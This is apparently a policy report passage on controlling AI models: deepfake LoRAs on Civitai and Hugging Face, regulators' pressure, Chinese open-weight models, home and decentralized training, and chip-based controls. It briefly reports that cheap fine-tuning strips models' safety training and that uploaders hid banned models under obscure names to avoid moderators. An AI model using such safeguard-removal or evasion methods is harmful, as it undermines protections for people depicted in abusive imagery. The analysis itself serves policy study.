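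A LoRA add-on does nothing without its base model, but a repository could hardly remove Stable Diffusion to stop a LoRA, because millions of people use that model lawfully. An archive of LoRAs does become less useful over time, because a LoRA trained for one base model usually does not work properly with a very different one. Someone has to remake it when users move to a newer generator.

Hawkins and colleagues counted these models mainly by the "Celebrity" tag, which Civitai let uploaders add. By the end of 2024, 34,439 models had this tag. They had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022, or roughly 430 times each. Four-fifths also had a LoRA tag. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

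The researchers then manually checked the names and descriptions of 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96 percent of those depicted women. Only 197 were on Hugging Face.

Neither count measures how many fake sexual images people made. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had "nude", but uploaders had a reason to avoid these tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. A model downloaded once can also produce any number of images.

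Other researchers have come up with very different totals:

| Source | What they counted | Models of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai models with the "Celebrity" tag, to December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, reported by 404 Media | Models that Civitai deleted after its May 2025 ban | At least 50,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Models found by keyword on eight sites, to May 2026 | 935 |

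The first two are fairly consistent. Uploaders added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024. At that rate, Civitai would have had about 46,000 of them by the time of the ban. Some models of real people never had the "Celebrity" tag.

The much lower figure from Wang and colleagues does not mean that 98 percent of the models disappeared. They searched for 99 words associated with prohibited uses, so they could easily have missed a model labelled only with a woman's name. They also started with the models that the sites' search engines returned, and did so after Civitai had deleted its collection.

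### Where the banned models went

Civitai announced its ban on models of real people on May 23, 2025, under pressure from payment companies. It gave uploaders a short time before deleting the models. Users had begun organizing an archive earlier that month, when Civitai said its rules would have to change. Hundreds of them joined a chat group, found copies of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some shared software that could transfer many files at once.

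By July, archivists had moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of the total if Civitai deleted about 50,000. That is a small share of the files, but the archivists may have started with the most popular models. Others probably survived on private computers and on sites that nobody counted.

The copies were also harder to find. Uploaders gave them uninformative names, so a search for an actress on Hugging Face would not turn up the model of her. People had to know about the separate index. The obscure names kept moderators from noticing the models, but they must also have stopped many casual users who would once have found them with an ordinary search on Civitai.

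*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studies forums where people make such images. Members often shared models and guides through temporary file-sharing sites and private messaging, which no repository controls. The paper still treats Civitai's ban as evidence that a repository can act effectively and that others can measure the result. However, its data begin on June 9, 17 days after the ban, so they can't show how much sharing there was before it.

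People who teach others may matter as much as the files. Medeiros and colleagues found that experienced members who shared guides and answered questions were linked to 56 percent of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. A repository's model cards and comments offer similar help to any visitor. Removing the cards and comments should slow the arrival of new producers, even if experienced ones already have everything they need.

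The effect on new models is less certain. Wang and colleagues found that people published 451 harmful models on Civitai in April 2025 and 446 in May, and infer that its stricter April rules had little effect. But these figures are very little evidence about the ban on models of real people, because it came near the end of May and only a small share of the models in their study depict real people. Makers of new LoRAs lost a large audience but not much money, since the "Celebrity" models had earned only about $1,500 in tips altogether.

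Newer tools also make the LoRAs less necessary, because many need only one photograph, which a classmate or colleague can easily get. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from the anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026, and about 56 percent depicted people who were not celebrities. Of the 1,451 sexual models that members shared, 864 were LoRAs of particular people, nearly all of them famous women. Deleting those LoRAs would help these women but would do little for a teenager whose classmate has her school photograph. To protect her, repositories would have to remove the general models and add-ons made for undressing people, which are fewer and can be used against many more people.

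### What Hugging Face did next

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions in July 2025. About a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still available. One was explicitly designed to make sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the sample images. A Hugging Face spokeswoman said staff were always working to identify material that broke the rules, and asked people to report it.

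Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had found. By July 24 the company had removed only some of them, and it had not banned the few users who had uploaded most of the collection. Nearly a year later, Wang and colleagues could still trace thousands of archived files to the site.

It was not entirely clear which rule the models broke. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues point to a clause against content published without the consent of the people in it, which would cover almost all of the models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* says that the re-uploaded models violated the bans on non-consensual sexual content and on sexual content involving minors. This reading fits models made for pornography better than it fits the two models of Vladimir Putin that the archivists had uploaded, which someone might use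 for satire.

Checking models at upload seems to work better than acting on reports afterward, at least when the rule is clear. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and was removing only five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai made for photorealistic images of minors. Cui and colleagues advise repositories to focus on preventing publication, because deleting a model later does not recover the copies. Repositories would then have to inspect uploads before anyone complains, which would delay lawful developers, most of whom upload nothing objectionable.

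### The change of terms after Australia's warning

Australia's eSafety Commissioner put legal pressure on Hugging Face later in 2025. Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children. eSafety raised concerns about whether the company was following Australia's mandatory standards, and Hugging Face changed its terms of service.

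The new terms require every account holder to take steps to reduce the risks of the models they upload, particularly the risk that people will use them to make child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism. If Hugging Face learns, from a user's report or its own checks, that an account holder has broken these terms, it must enforce them. If it does not, the Commissioner can take action against the company, including seeking penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

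The penalty therefore falls on Hugging Face, which is much easier to fine than an anonymous uploader. An uploader who ignores the terms risks losing an account that is free to replace. Hugging Face also has to enforce the terms only when it knows about a breach, so a file without a description could still stay on the site for a long time, and a company that wanted to avoid trouble might avoid looking very hard for breaches.

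The change also addresses only part of the problem of nudify models, because it concentrates on children and terrorism. Models that undress adults fall mainly under Hugging Face's older rules on consent. But these models can often be used on images of children too, so the Commissioner could argue that their uploaders have to guard against that use. Figures on removals since the change would be the simplest way to judge whether it worked, but eSafety has not published any.

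### Chinese open-weight models

Some American politicians are also worried about general-purpose models that companies download for lawful work. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairs had examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

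The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare these models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees' chairs think models could be even harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

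They also give a reason unrelated to dependence. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's weights, and the chairs say that removing the safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

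The report has 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- Build competitive American open-weight models.
- Set a standard for documenting where a model came from.
- Create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.
- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
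- Test Chinese models systematically.

A ban on downloading the models is not on Smalley's list.

The first argument against restricting the models is cost. Chinese models are much cheaper to use than leading American ones, according to a Mozilla study reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The chairs themselves found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that matched them on price and performance. If a restriction took effect before such an alternative existed, American companies would have higher bills or worse products, while their foreign competitors kept using the Chinese models.

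As with DeepSeek's R1, a company can use Alibaba's Qwen without sending its data to China. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant built on them handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. The models could still have hidden weaknesses or political biases, and the chairs warn that ordinary tests may miss them. That is a reason to improve tests for models from any country, but it does not show that Airbnb's assistant has harmed anyone.

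Restrictions on companies would also do little about hacking. The House report describes an attacker who broke into South Korean banks in autumn 2026 with the help of a DeepSeek model. A rule for federal contractors would not deter such an attacker.

Congress has also considered an approach based mainly on promotion. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would encourage people to adopt American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The bill would probably do less to remove Chinese models from sensitive systems, but it would not force anyone to give up a tool before a good replacement existed.

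### How far the open models trail

How much a company would lose by giving up Chinese models depends partly on how good the alternatives are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on an index of benchmark tests and looked for the first publicly available closed model that had matched it.

On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier. By this measure, switching from Kimi to Ergo would set a company back about three months. Amazon released Ergo on December 1, after the House report, so the chairs' complaint about the lack of an American alternative may already be a little out of date.

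Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found a similar gap between open and closed models, averaging four months since January 2026. These figures leave out models that laboratories have not released, so the gap to the best existing systems is larger. They also do not compare prices, which may matter more to a company that needs a model to summarize customer complaints.

Removing a dangerous model from a repository such as Hugging Face might only delay access to its capabilities, because another developer could release a model with similar abilities within months. That delay could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

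### Why a purchasing rule reaches further than a download ban

According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. The government therefore could not stop them by blocking payments to China. Blocking the developer's own service would not help either, because the companies do not need it. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity, but planned to release the weights so that others could host the model themselves.

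Hugging Face and other repositories would have to enforce a download ban, and it would affect only future downloads from sites that complied. A federal purchasing rule applies to the models a company uses, however it got them. A contractor that downloaded Qwen two years ago would have to stop using it for federal work or lose the contract.

| Who uses the Chinese model | Effect of a download ban | Effect of a purchasing rule |
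|---|---|---|
| A federal contractor that already has a copy | None on that copy | It must stop using the model for federal work |
| A contractor whose software supplier built the model into a product | Makes it harder for the supplier to get new versions | The contractor must ask the supplier, and perhaps replace the product |
| A consumer business with no federal contracts | Makes new versions harder to get | Usually none |
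| A person at home | Puts off some beginners | None |
| A criminal | Little | None |

A bill of materials would be most useful for the case in the second row. A defense contractor might buy a programming tool without knowing that its maker had started from a Chinese model. If the contract required a list of models, the contractor would have to ask, and the toolmaker would have a commercial reason to answer truthfully.

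But the list would only be as accurate as the suppliers' own records. A toolmaker may have started from a model that somebody else had modified and renamed, and may not know its origin. Smaller suppliers would probably find the paperwork hardest. Some might drop every model whose history they couldn't prove, including American ones.

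## Local and peer-to-peer AI without a central host

A purchasing rule can influence a company that wants federal contracts, but not a person who runs a downloaded model at home. Running the model also involves no host, bank or app store, and the main limit is the computer's memory. Governments can still punish what people do with the results, and someone who makes a fake nude at home usually needs a website or messaging service to spread it.

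### What fits on a home computer

The memory that a model's weights take up is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for published weights, and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The conversation also takes up memory. In a common design for models of this size, each token (a word or part of one) adds about a third of a megabyte, so a very long conversation of 100,000 tokens would take another 33 gigabytes.

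Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory and the newer RTX 5090 has 32, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs two of either. The RTX PRO 6000, a card for professional workstations, has 96. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes, for around $10,000.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Enough hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
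| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB | Most laptops |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two gaming cards |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | Three workstation cards |
| Marin, 535 billion | 1,070 GB | 268 GB | Apple's 512 GB desktop |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 H100 data-center chips |

A large model can run faster on a home computer if it uses only some of its parameters for each token, because the computer has to read every parameter it uses from memory. Marin, an open model described in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, or 11.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A desktop that reads 800 gigabytes a second could therefore write up to 70 tokens a second with Marin, but only three with a model that used all 535 billion.

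An enthusiast can run image generators and language models of up to about 70 billion parameters at home, and no host can withdraw them. The best open models are still out of reach, and nearly everyone who uses Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on a company with a data center. A home computer can run only one or a few copies of a model at a time, while a company can run thousands. A home user can still have a model attempt a problem many times, which Ansari lists among the substitutes for training, but has to wait for every attempt.

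Local users can also remove a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost of under $0.20, undid a model's safety training. The same attack worked on a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, but OpenAI could have shut the customer's account.

### Sharing a model that is too big for one machine

People can combine their computers to run a model too large for any one of the machines. With BigScience's *Petals*, each participant's computer loads some of the model's layers, and a request passes through the computers in order. The project supports models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. It reports speeds of up to 6 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model and 4 for a 180-billion-parameter model.

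The delay between computers limits how fast they can generate text, because each token has to pass through all of them before the next can start. If a request crosses four connections that each take 40 milliseconds, the network can't generate more than about six tokens a second, however fast the processors are. That is enough for a chat, but an AI agent that has to generate 100,000 tokens would need about four and a half hours at that rate.

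*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* describes a model intended to avoid network delay by producing a whole passage each time a request goes around the network. BlockTrain's developers ran a 75.8-billion-parameter model this way on three machines with data-center chips, but they were testing speed and had not trained a useful model of that size.

### Why slow connections hamper training

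Training is harder to spread across computers because their copies of the weights have to be kept in sync. In ordinary training, each computer calculates how every weight should change, and the computers combine these results before the next step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

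A large company can avoid this problem by linking its own data centers with fast cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run of this kind across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a worry that spreading training out would make it harder for governments to track who has the necessary computing power. Tracking should still be fairly easy when one company owns a dozen huge sites. The worry is more serious for training by a community over the internet, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats as a separate case.

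Community projects have found two main ways to exchange less data. In the first, every participant has a full copy of the model and sends updates rarely. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model like this:

1. Each participant trains its copy for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes, on text that the system has assigned to it.
2. It keeps only the largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096, and rounds them heavily. It saves the rest for later rounds.
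3. It uploads this update, which is 146 times smaller than the full set of changes.
4. A computer called the validator tests whether each update improves the model's predictions on a small sample of text. If an update helps more with other text than with the assigned text, the participant gets a negative score, because it may have copied somebody else's work.
5. Everyone downloads the best updates, at most 20, averages them and starts the next round.

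The participants earned tokens on the Bittensor network for this work. The validator also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate the average.

Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds per round, with each participant limited to uploading 110 megabits a second and downloading 500. These figures are inconsistent, because even a compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at that speed, and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes. The 70 seconds would be about right if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight processors. In that case, participants would have needed connections of around 4 gigabits a second, much faster than most homes have.

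The second method splits the model itself, so that participants can use smaller machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages. Each machine held one stage, and coordinating programs carried the intermediate results from one stage to the next. Each result would have taken more than three seconds to send uncompressed at 200 megabits a second, but the model's design made the results 100 times smaller. Several machines held copies of the same stage, and every 20 steps they averaged 5 percent of their weights in the background.

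This method becomes easier with larger models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the calculation within each one, so the processors are idle for a smaller share of the time. But a larger model may need more stages, and each stage adds a delay.

### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Who took part | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
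| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved participants at a time | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 in all, about 17 contributing at a time | about 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributors' machines, about 60 at a time | 3 × 10^22 |
| Marin, 2026 (data center) | 535 billion | about 18 trillion | One project | 2.7 × 10^24 |

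The Covenant-72B total is based on the usual six operations per parameter for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the total planned for Marin, which was to train for about three months on 11 racks of Nvidia chips. A university project using donated computing power could therefore plan more than five times as much computation as Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet when its developers described it in March 2026.

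The network's model, Covenant-72B, scored roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta had released almost three years earlier, in 2023, and trained on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B got 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it got 80.6 percent against Llama 2's 84.3 percent.

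Neither of the 2026 internet runs has a published cost, but their inefficiency gives some idea of the extra expense. Pluralis-8B processed 63 percent as much text per unit of available computing power as a comparable run in a data center. Its machines together had the rated computing power of about 40 H100s, so around 25 H100s in one building could have done the job in the same 40 days. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, that would cost a little over $70,000. For Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, but the system used only 16.9 of the updates and discarded the rest, about three in ten.

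The participants were also not typical home users. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data center chips. Pluralis-8B accepted gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, and more than half of its machines used an RTX 4090 or 5090. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, many times more than a gaming computer. Many contributors were probably using professional workstations or rented servers, and a contributor who rents a server can lose it if the cloud company objects.

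Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest models of the time. The internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they can attract enough computers to do so this decade. Even Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and was the largest of its kind, would have needed 100 days at its peak computing power to perform 2 × 10^25 operations. Covenant-72B falls within the range that Epoch AI gave for earlier internet runs, so it did not continue the twentyfold annual growth.

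A different kind of training suits networks better. Developers often improve a finished model by having it attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Separate computers can generate these attempts without waiting for one another. Prime Intellect, a company that specializes in training over networks, used more than 800 machines this way for its 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2, but then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized cluster.

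### What these networks still depend on

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized". Pluralis, the company behind it, operated a service that decided which machines could join and gave them temporary credentials. It could remove a machine by not renewing its credentials. During the run, the service received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted only 208, mostly because places were limited. Only Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last stages and averaged the weights, so a court order against the company would have stopped the run.

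Covenant-72B relied less on any one company but still had several central parts. Participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and the validator chose whose work counted.

| Central part | Example | Likely effect if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Pluralis's admission service | The run stops until someone replaces them |
| Storage companies and websites | Cloudflare for Covenant-72B, GitHub and Discord for Petals | A delay while the project moves |
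| Owners of large servers | Covenant-72B's participants | Slower training, or none if most of them leave |
| Token exchanges | Those that trade Bittensor's token, TAO | Participants can't easily turn rewards into money |

The developers can also fall out with the network that pays participants. On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI, which had led the Covenant-72B project, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the company's claim that a Bittensor co-founder, Jacob Steeves, still controlled the network. Covenant AI accused Steeves of cutting off its token rewards and selling tokens to put pressure on it. Steeves replied that he had no power to cut off rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15 percent after the announcement,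 which left participants who relied on it with less money to cover their electricity bills.

A government can use these dependencies only while the network is needed. Covenant AI has published its finished model under a license that lets anyone use it, so closing the network now would not affect existing copies. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a design in which no participant gets the whole model during or after training. If the design works, people could use the model only through the network, so shutting down enough machines would also shut down the model. Pluralis-8B did not fully achieve this separation. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever had all the weights, but Pluralis ran machines at every stage and could presumably have assembled the whole model.

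### Moving control to the chips

Home computers and networks both need processors, and very few companies make the advanced ones. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes using the chips as the point of control and leaving the models open.

Gomes argues that because only 30 countries have public cloud sites with AI chips, downloading an open model is the main way for most other countries to have AI under their own control. If governments restrict those downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unsupervised copies. Officials would then know less than before about how people use AI.

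The evidence for this is mixed. Gomes cites a smuggling ring that moved Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million in violation of American export controls. But the ring was reacting to chip controls, so it is at least as much a problem for Gomes's own proposal. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But those tools were public, and the survey did not measure what people do when they can't download a model. Civitai's ban on models of real people is a closer test, and users seem to have moved only about a tenth of the banned models to Hugging Face.

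The main technology Gomes discusses is called FlexHEG. It would put an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to check how people use the chip. It could confirm, for example, that a model's training had stayed below a certain number of operations without revealing the data or the weights. Gomes suggests three rules to start with:

- Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size.
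- The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which would prevent unauthorized copies.
- Chips would have to check in regularly, and their performance would be reduced if they didn't.

Under the first rule, removing a model's safeguards or making a LoRA of a classmate's face would fall below almost any threshold, because each takes so little computing power. Gomes criticizes existing laws for the same weakness. The second rule is hard to reconcile with keeping models open, since people could no longer download the most capable ones and run them wherever they liked.

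### Objections and the chips already sold

Gomes concedes several problems. Chipmakers have little reason to add these controls before a law requires them, although governments could offer looser export rules to those that do. Some military and industrial computers never connect to the internet. Their chips could carry a license that works offline for a limited time, but somebody would have to renew it in person. Today's protected computing systems also rely mostly on ordinary processors. In tests Gomes cites, graphics chips ran models about 12 times as fast, so for now the protected systems suit only small models.

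A government could also abuse the power to slow down or disable chips by using it against political opponents or a favored company's competitors. Even allied countries might refuse to buy chips that Washington could turn off. Gomes proposes that several parties must approve any such action, that a public record be kept of it, and that the rules expire unless governments renew them. Gomes also proposes an international body modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries would have to trust that body before they bought the chips, and setting it up would probably take years.

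The hardware people already own is the most serious limit for the services in this reference. Gomes accepts that older chips will work for years with few or no controls, and compares the transition to the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, when factories switched first and old equipment gradually wore out. Suppose every new AI chip had controls from now on and the world's AI computing power doubled each year. Even if none of the old chips wore out, they would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. A developer would struggle to build one of the largest clusters without new chips.

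But a small service needs far less than an eighth of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimated that the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in December 2025, not counting gaming cards. One percent of that capacity could hold about 8,700 compressed copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the earlier rough estimate, about 310 graphics cards could serve all 181 nudify sites. Their operators could keep using old cards long after all new cards had controls.
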